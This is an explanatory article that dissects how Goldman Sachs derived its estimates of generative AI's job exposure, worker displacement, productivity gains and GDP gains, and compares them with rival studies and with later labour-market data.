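# How Goldman Sachs estimated generative AI's effects on jobs and growth: methods and assumptions

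## From job tasks to the share of work exposed to AI

*The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* is a report that the investment bank Goldman Sachs issued to its clients on 26 March 2023. Two of the bank's economists, Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani, wrote it as part of Jan Hatzius's team. It covers generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or computer code on request. The team estimated that two-thirds of US occupations are exposed to some automation by AI, that the exposed work is equivalent to 300 million full-time jobs worldwide, and that AI could eventually raise global GDP (the value of everything the world produces in a year) by 7%.

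Goldman's economists were more cautious about their findings than most people who have since quoted them. They said their claims depended on generative AI delivering what its developers promised. They also left the findings out of Goldman's regular economic forecasts because they thought both the technology's capability and the speed of its adoption were too uncertain.

Goldman Sachs first estimates exposure, the share of an occupation's workload that AI could perform, whether or not it ever does. It uses exposure to infer how many workers AI will displace and how many will keep their jobs and produce more. It then estimates the gain in labour productivity (output per hour worked or per worker) from these two groups and from displaced workers who find new jobs. Finally, it uses the productivity gain to estimate the rise in GDP, which it spreads over ten years based on an assumption about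 timing. Because each step depends on the one before, an error in the exposure estimate affects every later figure.

### The ratings in O\*NET

The estimate uses data from O\*NET, a US Labor Department database that describes the tasks, activities and skills of over 900 occupations. One part sorts all work into a few dozen general activities, such as "getting information" or "handling and moving objects", so researchers can compare a nurse and a bookkeeper on the same list. People who hold the jobs supply much of this information, according to the National Center for O\*NET Development, and experts on particular occupations supply some of the rest.

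In the U.S. Department of Labor's *Appendix G OE Work Activities Questionnaire Sept 2021*, respondents rate how important each activity is to the occupation, from 1 (not important) to 5 (extremely important), and what level of the activity the occupation needs, from 1 to 7. The second rating is the difficulty level. Its scale has printed examples at three points. For the activity "getting information", they are following a standard blueprint at 2, reviewing a budget at 4 and studying international tax laws at 6.

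For these general activities, O\*NET measures how much they matter and how hard they are, but not how much of the working day they fill. According to the National Research Council's *A Database for a Changing Economy* (2010), an early trial version of the questionnaire included a question on how often workers perform each activity, but the current version does not.

### From 13 activities to a share of workload

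Briggs and Kodnani reviewed the literature on likely uses of generative AI and judged 13 work activities open to automation. All 13 deal with information in some way. They include getting, processing, analysing, recording and interpreting it, as well as scheduling, planning and administrative work. Their paper gives the total number of activities as 39, but O\*NET OnLine's *Browse by Work Activities* lists 41. Crawford, Reeder and colleagues (2021), in *O\*NET Level Scale Anchor Updates*, counted 123 examples on the difficulty scales, which also implies 41 activities, at three examples each. Briggs and Kodnani do not explain the difference. If they left two activities out of their averages, their exposure estimates are too high, by about a twentieth where all activities have equal weight.

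Goldman Sachs's baseline, its central case, assumes that AI can do the 13 activities up to difficulty level 4. The paper's appendix gives sample tasks for each activity. In processing information, the baseline AI can work out the cost of shipping packages (level 2) and calculate adjustments for insurance claims (level 4), but not compile data for a complex scientific report (level 6). In scheduling, it can book patients into a fixed timetable (level 2) and prepare the rota for salesclerks in a large store (level 4), but not organise a conference with parallel sessions (level 6).

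For each occupation, the authors then calculate the share of activities that AI can do, weighted by importance and complexity. They have not published the exact formula. An invented occupation, similar to a care coordinator in a clinic, shows how the calculation could work if each activity's weight is its importance multiplied by its level of complexity.

| Activity | Importance | Level | Weight | One of the 13? | Exposed weight, ceiling 4 | Exposed weight, ceiling 5 |
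|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting information | 4 | 3 | 12 | yes | 12 | 12 |
| Administrative activities | 4 | 3 | 12 | yes | 12 | 12 |
| Analysing data | 3 | 5 | 15 | yes | 0 | 15 |
| Caring for others | 4 | 4 | 16 | no | 0 | 0 |
| Handling objects | 2 | 2 | 4 | no | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 59 | | 24 | 39 |

Exposure is 24/59, or 41%. Raising the ceiling by one level would include the data analysis and increase exposure to 39/59, or 66%. Weighting by importance alone would change the first figure to 8/17, or 47%. Weighting by complexity as well lowers exposure here because the hardest of the 13 activities has the most weight and is above the ceiling.

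Finally, the authors set exposure to zero for any occupation whose workers spend a significant share of their time outdoors or doing physical labour. They do not say what share counts as significant.

### What each headline figure counts

The two-thirds figure is the share of occupations in which AI could do some of the work. An occupation with 5,000 workers counts as much as one with five million. In most of the exposed occupations, between 25% and 50% of the workload is exposed.

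Hatzius and colleagues weighted each occupation by its number of workers and estimated that AI could automate 25% of current US work. This is consistent with the 25-50% band, since the total would be 25% if two-thirds of work had an average exposure in the middle of that band. A similar calculation with European employment data gave 24% for the euro area.

The share of work exposed varies widely around the US average, from 46% in office and administrative support and 44% in legal work to 6% in construction and 4% in installation, maintenance and repair. Some results in between look wrong. Computer and mathematical occupations are at 29%, below sales (31%) and community and social service (33%). Farming, fishing and forestry is at 28%, above the national average, although the method is supposed to set outdoor jobs to zero. The authors don't explain either result.

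To produce a global estimate, Goldman Sachs adjusted the US and European estimates for each country's mix of industries. It assumed no effect on farming in emerging economies, where farming differs greatly from that in rich countries. This gives 18% of global work exposed to AI, or the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs. That figure adds up parts of jobs, so four people with a quarter of their work exposed count as one full-time job, and the number of people whose jobs are partly exposed must be far larger.

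It is unclear how many jobs the 300 million figure is based on. It is 18% of only about 1.7 billion jobs, but more than three billion people work worldwide, and 18% of all of them would be nearer 600 million. Hatzius and colleagues do not publish a job count that would explain the difference. They may have counted only the countries that Goldman's economists follow, since they limit their global productivity estimate in that way. Until the base is known, the 18% is safer to quote than the 300 million.

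Reporters have also confused workload with workers. The trade publication Chief Investment Officer wrote of the exposed occupations that "25% to 50% of workers could end up replaced by machines." Goldman Sachs' summary, *Generative AI could raise global GDP by 7 percent*, gives the same range for the workload of those occupations. The misreading would mean that AI replaces between a sixth and a third of all US workers. The bank's baseline is 7%, because it assumes that AI replaces workers only in jobs that are at least half exposed.

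### How far the 25% depends on the ceiling

The authors also estimated US exposure with different limits on the difficulty of tasks AI can do. "Much less powerful" AI, which stops at level 2, lowers exposure to 14%. (Their example of such work, skimming a short article for its main point, is rated level 1 in their appendix.) Slightly less powerful AI gives 20%, slightly more powerful AI 26%, and "much more powerful" AI, which reaches level 6, only 27%. In another scenario, AI works together with robots, and including physical and outdoor jobs raises exposure to 35%.

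The national figure barely rises when the ceiling is raised above level 4, which is strange. In the invented occupation, one extra level added 25 points, and real professional work often falls in that range. Andy Matuschak, in *Will generative AI cause catastrophic economic dislocation?*, his reading notes on the Goldman report, pointed out that O\*NET puts getting information at level 5.35 for market research analysts. A strict ceiling of 4 would exclude all of an analyst's information-gathering, although a good part of it must be easier than that average, while a ceiling of 6 would include all of it. The exposure of whole professions should therefore jump between the baseline and the most powerful scenario, and the national figure should jump with it.

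A softer rule, which counts the part of each activity that lies below the ceiling, would explain the pattern. Under this rule, a level-5 activity counts for four-fifths when the ceiling is 4. The invented occupation then has an exposure of 37% at a ceiling of 2, 61% at 4 and 66% at 6. These figures rise in a similar pattern to Goldman's 14%, 25% and 27%, whereas the strict rule's 0%, 41% and 66% do not. One invented occupation is not enough to establish which formula the economists used, but anyone trying to reproduce the 25% from the published description will have to choose one, and the choice greatly affects the results for individual occupations.

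Assuming a more capable AI raises the national share of work exposed to AI only slightly, while including physical work raises it by ten percentage points. All six scenarios use the same list of 13 activities, which is the assumption that most needs testing.

The authors compare their 25% estimate with those of five earlier studies, which range from 23% to 47%, and conclude that theirs is on the conservative side. They attribute this mainly to their narrower focus, since some of the other studies include robotics and related technologies. The comparison is looser than it appears, because the 25% counts parts of jobs while the highest estimate counts whole jobs. That 47%, from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne in 2013, is the share of US workers in occupations at high risk of automation.

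### Judgement, difficulty and cost

Two economists chose the 13 activities by judgement in early 2023, and two of the omissions are hard to defend. They left out "thinking creatively", although they treat the ability to produce original content as a defining feature of generative AI. They also left out "working with computers", which in O\*NET's definition includes programming. O\*NET's example for the middle of that activity's difficulty scale is writing software to keep track of parts in an inventory. Leaving this activity out probably explains the low figure for computer occupations. Yet when Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, sorted millions of conversations with Claude by O\*NET task in 2025, computer and mathematical work was the largest category, with over a third of the total.

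Such counts are also biased, because they cover one company's users and show where people already use AI rather than what it could do. They are still a useful check on a list drawn up in advance.

Another problem with the difficulty scale is that it measures what people find demanding. Testing a car's transmission is level 2 on the scale for identifying objects, actions and events, which is well within the reach of Goldman's baseline AI, though a chatbot cannot drive the car. Levels also do not line up across activities. Interpreting how foreign tax laws apply to US exports is level 4 under one activity, while studying international tax laws is level 6 under another. According to the National Research Council, some of the people who tried out early versions of the questionnaire found the examples unfamiliar or confusing. The examples date from the mid-1990s, and Crawford and colleagues replaced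 or revised only 32 of the 123 in 2021. The ratings are probably good enough to rank occupations, but they were never meant to measure machine ability, and a cutoff at exactly 4 relies heavily on their precision.

The exposure estimate leaves out cost. Work counts as exposed if AI could do it, even where a person would do it more cheaply or a firm would have to rebuild its systems first. Economists who count only work that would be profitable to automate get much lower numbers. Daron Acemoglu's estimate for the following ten years is 4.6% of tasks.

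### A rival estimate, task by task

A few days before the Goldman report, researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania released *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a more detailed attempt to answer the same question. They also used O\*NET, but worked from its 19,265 occupation-specific tasks and 2,087 detailed activities. They set no ceiling on task difficulty. Human raters and the AI model GPT-4 judged whether a language model would cut the time each item takes by at least half, with no loss of quality. They separated tasks that a chatbot alone could speed up from those that would need extra software built around it.

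About 15% of tasks count as exposed with the chatbot alone. Including the extra software raises the share to 47% on the human ratings and 56% on GPT-4's. The paper's preferred measure gives half weight to tasks that need the extra software, which puts the share at 31% on the human ratings and 35% on GPT-4's.

Eloundou and colleagues' estimates are broadly similar to Goldman's, though a little higher. They put 80% of US workers in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% in occupations with at least half. The matching shares in Goldman's baseline are 70% and 7%. The similarity is partly a coincidence, because the two studies define exposure differently. Goldman counts work that AI could take over, while Eloundou and colleagues count a whole task as exposed if AI saves at least half the time it takes. If all tasks took equally long and AI saved only that minimum, exposure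 of 47% of tasks would mean saving a little under a quarter of working time.

The larger disagreement is about which jobs are exposed. Eloundou and colleagues found that programming and writing skills are associated with high exposure. That finding fits how people later used AI better than Goldman's estimate of 29% exposure for computer occupations.

Their ratings are judgements too. The raters knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations, and on the preferred measure GPT-4's labels matched the human ones only about two-thirds of the time. They also found that even a detailed activity could be misleading. "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both an online merchant, who can do it entirely on a computer, and a casino cashier, who hands over money in person. Goldman used about one-fiftieth as many activities, so each one must cover more such differences.

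### AI in 2026 against the 2023 assumptions

The baseline's level-4 ceiling, which stops at tasks like reviewing a budget, is now far too low for work done on a computer. The AI models of late 2026 can compile data for a complex scientific report, explain a physics experiment to a general audience and work through international tax law, all of which are level-6 examples in Goldman's appendix. They still make mistakes, and some level-6 work, such as checking on a patient in critical care, must be done in person.

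Physical work has changed less. Robots that run on general-purpose AI models are mostly in trials or narrow factory roles, so assuming zero exposure for physical jobs is still roughly right today, though harder to defend for the next ten years.

Goldman's economists nonetheless based a later growth forecast on figures of 25% of tasks in advanced economies and 10-20% of work in emerging ones. Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* describes that forecast. Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (March 2026) repeats the 25% and 300 million figures, but describes the 25% as a share of "all work hours", which cannot be calculated from O\*NET's importance and difficulty ratings alone, and the 300 million as "jobs" rather than the equivalent of full-time jobs.

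Keeping the 25% estimate makes some sense because, in Goldman's own scenarios, an AI that reached level 6 would raise it only to 27%. Most of the abilities AI has gained since 2023 could change the estimate only if Goldman's economists added activities to their list of 13, starting with programming.

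## From exposed work to displaced, assisted and re-employed workers

Exposure, the share of a job that AI could do, does not by itself determine whether the worker keeps the job, so Hatzius and colleagues apply a simple rule. They count a job as replaced if its exposure is at least 50%, complemented if it is 10-49%, and unaffected if it is below 10%. In a complemented job, AI takes over part of the work while the worker stays and produces more. By this rule, AI replaces 7% of current US employment, complements 63% and leaves 30% unaffected. The replaced jobs are mostly in legal and administrative work.

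The economists adopt the thresholds "for illustration" and offer no evidence for either one. The 7% still became the displacement figure in their baseline.

### The cut-off at 50%

Small changes in the inputs can move a whole occupation across the replacement threshold. Raising the difficulty ceiling from 4 to 5 increased the invented clinic job's exposure from 41% to 66%, which reclassified all its workers from complemented to replaced. The same could happen without any improvement in AI. If survey respondents had rated the job's data analysis at level 4 instead of 5, its exposure would be 64% under the baseline ceiling. Many real jobs are probably close to the threshold too, since most exposed occupations have 25-50% of their workload exposed. Hatzius and colleagues do not show how the 7% would change with a threshold of 40% or 60%.

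A cut-off is also a poor model of how firms reorganise work. If ten workers each have 40% exposure, their employer could cut four posts and still have enough people for the tasks AI cannot do, but the rule keeps all ten. At 60% exposure, the rule counts all ten as displaced, even though there is still enough work for four.

AI would displace 25% of US workers if firms cut jobs strictly in proportion to exposure, but it might displace almost none if they used all the saved time to produce more. The exposure data are compatible with both outcomes. Goldman's economists later applied a proportional rule to the uses AI already had in 2025. They estimated that 2.5% of US jobs would be at risk if those uses spread across the economy and employment fell in line with the efficiency gains.

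Past disruptions suggest that even badly hit occupations don't disappear, at least for some years. In October 2026 Goldman examined 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted most, including typists, travel agents and bank tellers. Their employment fell by an average of 25% over five years, according to 赵's article *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Photo processing had the largest fall, at almost 60%.

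The effect on workers also depends on which tasks AI takes over, as Neil Thompson of MIT explained on a Goldman Sachs podcast in June 2026. Satellite navigation automated the most expert part of taxi driving, knowing the routes. Wages fell, but many more people could do the work, and the number of drivers grew. Spell-checkers automated the least expert part of proofreading, so there were fewer proofreaders, but they earned more. The two jobs could have had the same exposure, in which case the 50% rule would have put them in the same category.

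### Where displaced workers go

In the 2023 baseline, most displaced workers find new jobs that are "only slightly less productive" than their old ones. Hatzius and colleagues expect AI to create some of these jobs directly, as information technology created web design and digital marketing. They expect others to arise because AI will raise incomes, leading people to spend more on services such as health care, education and restaurant meals.

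Hatzius and colleagues rely mainly on a 2022 study by the economist David Autor and others, which found that 60% of US workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940. From this they infer that new occupations account for over 85% of employment growth since then. The inference works if employment in 1940 was about 30% of today's. For every 100 workers today, employment would then have grown by 70, and the 60 workers in new occupations would be 86% of that growth.

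This shows where the additional workers ended up, but not that technology created a job for each worker it displaced, because employment also grew with the population. The new occupations also emerged over eighty years, and a bookkeeper who loses her job at 50 gets little help from an occupation that appears when she is 75.

The second piece of evidence gives less support to the assumption that displaced workers find new jobs. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2019) separated technology's effect on the demand for labour into the work it took away and the new work it created. The two were roughly equal for the first few decades after the Second World War, but since the 1980s technology has displaced workers faster than it has created new roles for them. Autor's long period combines both eras, and the later one is that of computers and software, the technologies most like AI. Hatzius and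 colleagues partly concede this, writing that AI's direct effect on the demand for labour could be negative in the near term if it follows the pattern of earlier information technology. Yet they still assume that most displaced workers find nearly equivalent jobs.

Goldman's later research casts doubt on the assumption that displaced workers find new jobs that are only "slightly" less productive, as far as pay reflects productivity. In April 2026 its economists Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels used four decades of survey data on more than 20,000 Americans to follow people who lost jobs in occupations that technology was shrinking. Lichtenberg (2026) described the results in the Fortune article *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects*. Workers displaced from these occupations took about a month longer to find a job than other displaced workers, and their loss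 of real earnings on re-employment was over 3% larger. Over ten years their real earnings grew almost 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never been displaced. Many had moved down into more routine work, because the technology that eliminated their jobs had also reduced the value of their skills. Younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much as the others.

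Mei found in October 2026 that workers displaced from AI-exposed jobs since 2025 also needed about a month longer than other displaced workers to find a new job. They were roughly 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*. The extra delay in returning to full-time work was about five weeks for those aged 35 and over and three weeks for younger people. The one-year figure calls for caution because it comes from a government survey that recorded who was working in January 2026, when hardly anyone displaced in 2025 had been out of work for a full year.

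These losses are serious for the workers concerned, but they barely affect the estimate of GDP. If 7% of workers ended up in jobs 10% less productive than their old ones, output would be about 0.7% lower, compared with a projected productivity gain of 15%. The loss would be larger, at over 2%, if a third of the displaced workers never worked again.

### From 7% to 9%

Goldman has revised its displacement figure since 2023, and the method has changed more than the number.

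| Date | US workers displaced | Method | Peak rise in unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 7% | Jobs with at least 50% exposure | None given |
| August 2025 | 6-7% (range 3-14%) | Accounts differ | 0.5pp |
| January 2026 | 6-7% | 15% productivity gain and its historical link to job loss | 0.6pp |
| June 2026 | About 9% | 15% productivity gain × 0.5-0.6 | Under 1pp |
| October 2026 | Up to 9%, plus a 3% drag from slower hiring | As in June, with a separate estimate for hiring | Not part of the revision |

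It is unclear how Goldman Sachs arrived at the 6-7% figure. Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025) links it to a review of over 800 occupations by Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong. They considered how repetitive the tasks are, how much harm AI's errors would do, how closely the tasks depend on each other, and how valuable the exposed tasks are compared with wages. In January 2026, however, the same two economists derived the figure from the 15% productivity gain and "the historical relationship between technologically driven productivity gains and job loss" (quoted in Edwards, *‘Humans could go the way of horses’*, 2026). PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026) supports the second account because it describes the old method as based on the "stock" of unemployed workers.

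The published numbers fit that account only roughly. In August 2025 Briggs and Dong estimated that each 1pp of technology-driven productivity growth had historically raised unemployment by 0.3pp. Multiplied by 15, that gives 4.5%. The October 2026 note raised the top of the range for this effect to 0.4pp, which gives 6%. The historical relationship alone therefore reaches, at most, the bottom of the 6-7% range. The original figure may have come from the occupational review, with the historical relationship used later to justify it, but Goldman's accounts do not make this clear.

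The June 2026 calculation is much clearer. Unemployment figures miss displaced workers who go straight to another job or stop looking for one, so Briggs switched to the "flow" of workers out of their jobs. In the historical data, each 1% of technology-driven productivity raised the job destruction rate by 0.5-0.6% over the following two years. For a 15% gain:

- 0.5 × 15 = 7.5%
- 0.6 × 15 = 9%

The 9% figure is the top of the range. Briggs equates it with 15 million workers, and the midpoint would be nearly 14 million. In June he said "around" nine percent, but in his October note he wrote "up to" 9%, which is more accurate. The productivity forecast stayed at 15% when the figure rose from 6-7%, so the increase comes from counting a different group of people and is not evidence that Goldman now expects AI to be more disruptive.

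The new figure no longer uses the 50% rule, but it scales directly with the estimated 15% productivity gain. A gain of 10% would displace 5-6% of workers, and a gain of 30% would displace 15-18%. The 50% rule may still affect the figure indirectly, because the 2023 team based its productivity estimate partly on the 7% displacement figure. The multiplication also assumes that a 15% gain has 15 times the effect of a 1% gain. The true effect could be smaller if workers see a slow change coming and adapt, or larger if so many need new jobs at once that each has more trouble finding one.

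The October note added the effect on hiring. Each 1% gain in productivity lowered the hiring rate by about 0.2 percentage points, so a 15% gain would reduce employment by a further 3%.

### Unemployment and recessions

Goldman expects unemployment to rise by far less than the number of workers displaced, because most would be out of work only temporarily. Displacing 15 million workers over ten years means an average of 1.5 million a year. If each took a full year to find a job, an extra 1.5 million people would be unemployed at any time, or about 0.9% of the workforce. Most would need less time, so Briggs estimates a peak effect of under 1 percentage point.

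The result holds only if the losses are spread evenly. *Don't Expect an AI Job Apocalypse* (Faster, Please!, 2026) summarises the January 2026 scenarios, in which either faster adoption or a more labour-displacing AI doubles the peak from about 0.6pp to 1.2pp. A combined downside case raises it to 2.4pp, or roughly four million people.

Briggs's October findings make an even spread of job losses over time look unlikely. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady while the economy grew, but dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not recover afterwards. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers* that employment across the 25 disrupted occupations fell by an extra 4% over five years for each point that national unemployment rose. If half of the 15 million losses came in a two-year recession,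 that would be 3.75 million a year, over 2% of the workforce, at a time when few employers were hiring. Goldman's estimate of under 1pp is for a smooth transition, which its own historical evidence suggests is unlikely.

### The labour market in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 Goldman's economists found no significant link between AI exposure and job growth, unemployment, layoffs or pay across the US economy. By April 2026 they could measure a small effect. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) presents an analysis by Elsie Peng that separates jobs where AI can substitute for workers from those where it augments them. Customer service representatives and interior designers are both exposed to AI, but AI is more likely to assist designers because they do more unstructured work and have to visit sites.

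Peng estimated that AI had reduced US job growth by about 16,000 a month over the past year and raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. Augmentation added about 9,000 jobs a month, so the net loss of 16,000 implies that substitution removed about 25,000. The true net loss was probably smaller, because the estimate does not fully count hiring to build data centres or the extra demand from AI-related income gains. Her results support the 2023 report's idea that AI replaces some workers and helps others, and show why exposure alone cannot separate the two groups.

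Goldman also counts layoffs that companies attribute to AI. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported a total of 208,000 from May 2023 to October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, whereas displacing 15 million workers in ten years would take 125,000 a month. But the count is a poor measure of displacement because it leaves out hiring freezes and jobs that companies do not refill, and it relies on what employers choose to announce. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas separately counted a record 38,579 AI-attributed cuts in May 2026 and 1,265 in October. AI's real effect on jobs is unlikely to have shrunk that much in five months.

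The broader data show few layoffs of any kind. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that average weekly claims for unemployment benefits were at a record low in November 2026, and that Goldman's economists expected one more year of low hiring and low firing before AI displacement grew. They may be right that the losses will come in a recession. But layoffs would also be low now if AI were going to displace few workers, and only a recession could show which explanation is correct.

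Hiring has weakened, especially of young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford reported in August 2026 that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was about 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed jobs. They attributed this gap mainly to reduced hiring and found no comparable gap for experienced workers. AI is not the only possible cause of weak hiring overall. Briggs blamed tariffs and lower immigration for the slowdown in job growth in the second half of 2025.

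This pattern is a problem for the 9% estimate. In Goldman's historical data, technology affected employment more through people leaving or losing their jobs than through slower hiring, which is why the October note gives 9% for the first and 3% for the second. So far AI seems to be acting mostly through slower hiring. If that continues, counts of displaced workers will miss many of the people AI harms, because they leave out people who never got a first job.

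### Whether new jobs will keep pace

Briggs does not expect permanent job losses. On the June 2026 podcast, he argued that the US economy creates around 30 million jobs a year and destroys 29 million, so a 5% faster pace of job creation would absorb everyone AI displaces. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of 30 million is 1.5 million a year, or 15 million over ten years.

Acemoglu, speaking on the same podcast, said "there is no general law of economics" that makes job creation match job destruction, and he rejected the premise that history guarantees it. The balance has varied between periods. Since 1980 the economy has created fewer jobs than before for people without a college degree, and the share of men in that group who have work has fallen considerably. A repeat of those decades, this time with office jobs disappearing, would be enough to produce the limited losses he expects.

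Acemoglu expects net job losses of less than 2-4% within five years, and larger ones over 10 to 15 years if companies keep investing in AI that replaces workers instead of AI that complements them. His forecast is more pessimistic than Briggs's, even though Briggs's figure is higher, because Briggs's 9% counts workers who have to change jobs, all of whom he expects to find new ones eventually.

Briggs's turnover figures show that American workers change jobs in very large numbers. This is good evidence that the labour market can handle 1.5 million more moves a year, but weaker evidence that the additional jobs will exist. The 1.5 million looks small because he presents it as 5% of all the jobs created in a year, most of which only replace jobs destroyed. The net gain is about one million jobs a year, so if AI destroyed an extra 1.5 million, employment would shrink by half a million a year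 unless job creation sped up. He and Acemoglu disagree about whether it will.

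## From labour savings to productivity and GDP

Hatzius and colleagues estimate the gain in labour productivity by adding up three effects. Firms save the labour costs of the workers AI displaces, exposed workers who keep their jobs produce more, and displaced workers produce again once they find new jobs. In the baseline, these effects add about 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth for ten years. US productivity had recently been growing at about 1.5% a year, so AI would double the growth rate, and output per worker would be roughly 15% higher after ten years than without AI.

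A hypothetical economy of 100 workers shows how the effects combine. At the start, each worker produces 100 units a year, so the economy produces 10,000.

1. AI takes over the work of seven people. The other 93 and the AI still produce 10,000 units, so output per worker rises to 107.5.
2. AI also assists 63 of the remaining workers, who produce 20% more after ten years. Total output rises to 11,260 and output per worker to 121.
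3. The seven displaced workers find jobs in which they produce 90 units each. Total output rises to 11,890, but output per worker slips to 119 because the new jobs are less productive than the average.

Re-employing the seven therefore raises GDP but slightly lowers average productivity. Average productivity would be highest if they never worked again, so productivity can boom even if displaced workers have not found jobs.

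The invented economy gains 19%, more than Goldman's 15%, even though its 20% gain for assisted workers is at the low end of the evidence the bank cites. Hatzius and colleagues give only the total for each scenario, not the size of its three parts, so readers have to infer the reason for the difference.

### Five studies of early adopters

Most of the baseline gain comes from workers who keep their jobs. The evidence for this gain is five studies, published between 2019 and 2022, of firms that had adopted earlier kinds of AI. Adoption raised annual growth in output per worker at these firms by 6.8, 2.7, 2.6, 1.9 and 1.7pp. The median is 2.6pp, and Hatzius and colleagues describe the usual range as 2-3pp.

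Firms that adopt a new technology early are often better managed than rivals, and they may hire more skilled staff or buy other software at the same time, so some would have pulled ahead without AI. Part of their gain may also come from taking customers from competitors, which does not raise the national average. A gain of 2.6pp a year would also have to continue for a decade, compounding to 29%. Studies from 2019 to 2022 could hardly have tracked modern AI for that long.

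Goldman may also count some labour savings twice. A firm's output per worker rises when it cuts staff, so the five studies may already include some of the savings that Goldman adds separately. But the studies may also understate the gains among workers exposed to AI, because they average over all of a firm's workers, including those whose jobs AI does not affect.

Hatzius and colleagues warn that generative AI differs enough from its predecessors to make the results "hard to extrapolate", but they still use those results in the baseline.

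A rough reconstruction, which is not Goldman's published method, suggests that the bank used the five studies cautiously. If 63% of workers gain 2-3pp a year, the national gain is 1.3-1.9pp. The bank's scenario with no displacement gives only 1.2pp in the text and 1.3pp in the chart. Briggs (2023) repeated the 1.3pp in a set of slides, *The Economic Potential of Generative AI*. Without displacement, the 7% of workers who would have lost their jobs presumably get AI's help too, so the gain is spread over 70% of workers. Each then gains 1.7-1.9pp a year, which matches the two lowest of the five studies.

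### Why slightly stronger AI nearly doubles the gain

Hatzius and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the tasks AI can do and the number of workers it displaces. The last column below shows each scenario's productivity gain divided by its exposure estimate.

| Scenario | US work exposed | Productivity gain a year | Gain per 10 points of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much less powerful AI | 14% | 0.3pp | 0.2pp |
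| Slightly less powerful AI | 20% | 0.8pp | 0.4pp |
| Baseline | 25% | 1.5pp | 0.6pp |
| Slightly more powerful AI | 26% | 2.4pp | 0.9pp |
| Much more powerful AI | 27% | 2.9pp | 1.1pp |
| Baseline AI, no displacement | 25% | 1.2-1.3pp | 0.5pp |
| Baseline AI, more displacement | 25% | 2.4pp | 1.0pp |

Moving from the baseline to the most powerful AI raises exposure by only two percentage points but nearly doubles the productivity gain. The paper does not explain why. The 50% rule may be the cause, though this is an inference. If slightly higher exposure pushes many jobs over the threshold, the model counts all of their wages as saved.

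The threshold probably cannot explain the whole jump. In Goldman's scenarios, displacing 7% of workers instead of none adds 0.2-0.3pp. At that rate, another 1.4pp would require a further third to a half of all workers to lose their jobs, which is hard to reconcile with an average exposure of 27%. Displacement cannot explain the weakest scenario either, because its 0.3pp is far below the 1.2pp from baseline AI with no displacement. The economists probably also assumed that stronger AI helps each assisted worker more. That assumption is reasonable, but they did not publish it, and the range of 0.3-2.9pp depends heavily on it.

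### From 1.4pp a year to 7% of world GDP

Hatzius and colleagues extended the US result to other countries by assuming that differences in industry mix explain most of the differences in productivity gains. The average gain across the countries Goldman covers, weighted by GDP at market exchange rates, is 1.4pp a year over ten years. They say that AI could eventually raise annual global GDP by 7%, or almost $7 trillion.

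A gain of 1.4pp a year for ten years compounds to about 15%, twice the published 7%. Neither the report nor the summary on Goldman Sachs's website explains the difference.

A revision seven months later may help explain the 7% estimate. Cabral (2023), in *Generative AI's economic contribution likely to rise, Goldman Sachs says*, reported that the bank now expected a long-run gain of 10-15%, and gave its earlier estimate as 7-13%. The new range assumed that AI does not displace workers permanently and that "the capital stock rises to match productivity improvements". Perhaps the 7% estimate assumed no such rise in capital. Without more equipment and buildings, more productive workers cannot make full use of their abilities, and output rises only in proportion to labour's share of income. If that share is about half worldwide, a 14% gain in labour productivity becomes a 7% gain in GDP. This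 explanation is a guess, and Goldman may instead have allowed for slower adoption in emerging economies.

The dollar figure has the same problem. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, quotes a Goldman estimate that a 15% productivity gain would be worth around $4.5 trillion a year to the US. If the world total were still $7 trillion, only $2.5 trillion would be left for all other countries, which together produce about three-quarters of the world's output.

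### The figures of 2024

By June 2024 Goldman was quoting a US productivity gain of about 9% and a GDP gain of 6.1% over the next decade. Both estimates are derived from the same 15% figure as before. Briggs explained them in *Gen AI* (Nathan and Grimberg, 2024), a collection of articles and interviews from the bank's research department.

| Figure | What rises | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | US labour productivity and GDP | Full adoption, and capital grows to match |
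| 9.2% | US total factor productivity | 15% multiplied by labour's 62% share of output |
| 6.1% | US GDP by 2034 | Partial adoption, before offsetting effects |

Total factor productivity is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. Giving workers more machines raises labour productivity, but it raises total factor productivity only if output grows by more than the added capital would explain. In Briggs's calculation, growth in capital accounts for the gap of about 6 percentage points between 9.2% and 15%.

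Briggs calls the 9.2% rise in total factor productivity an estimate for the next decade, but he derives it from a gain that arrives only at full adoption. He estimates that AI will have raised GDP 6.1% by 2034. If both figures covered the same ten years, GDP would rise by less than total factor productivity during an investment boom, which makes little sense.

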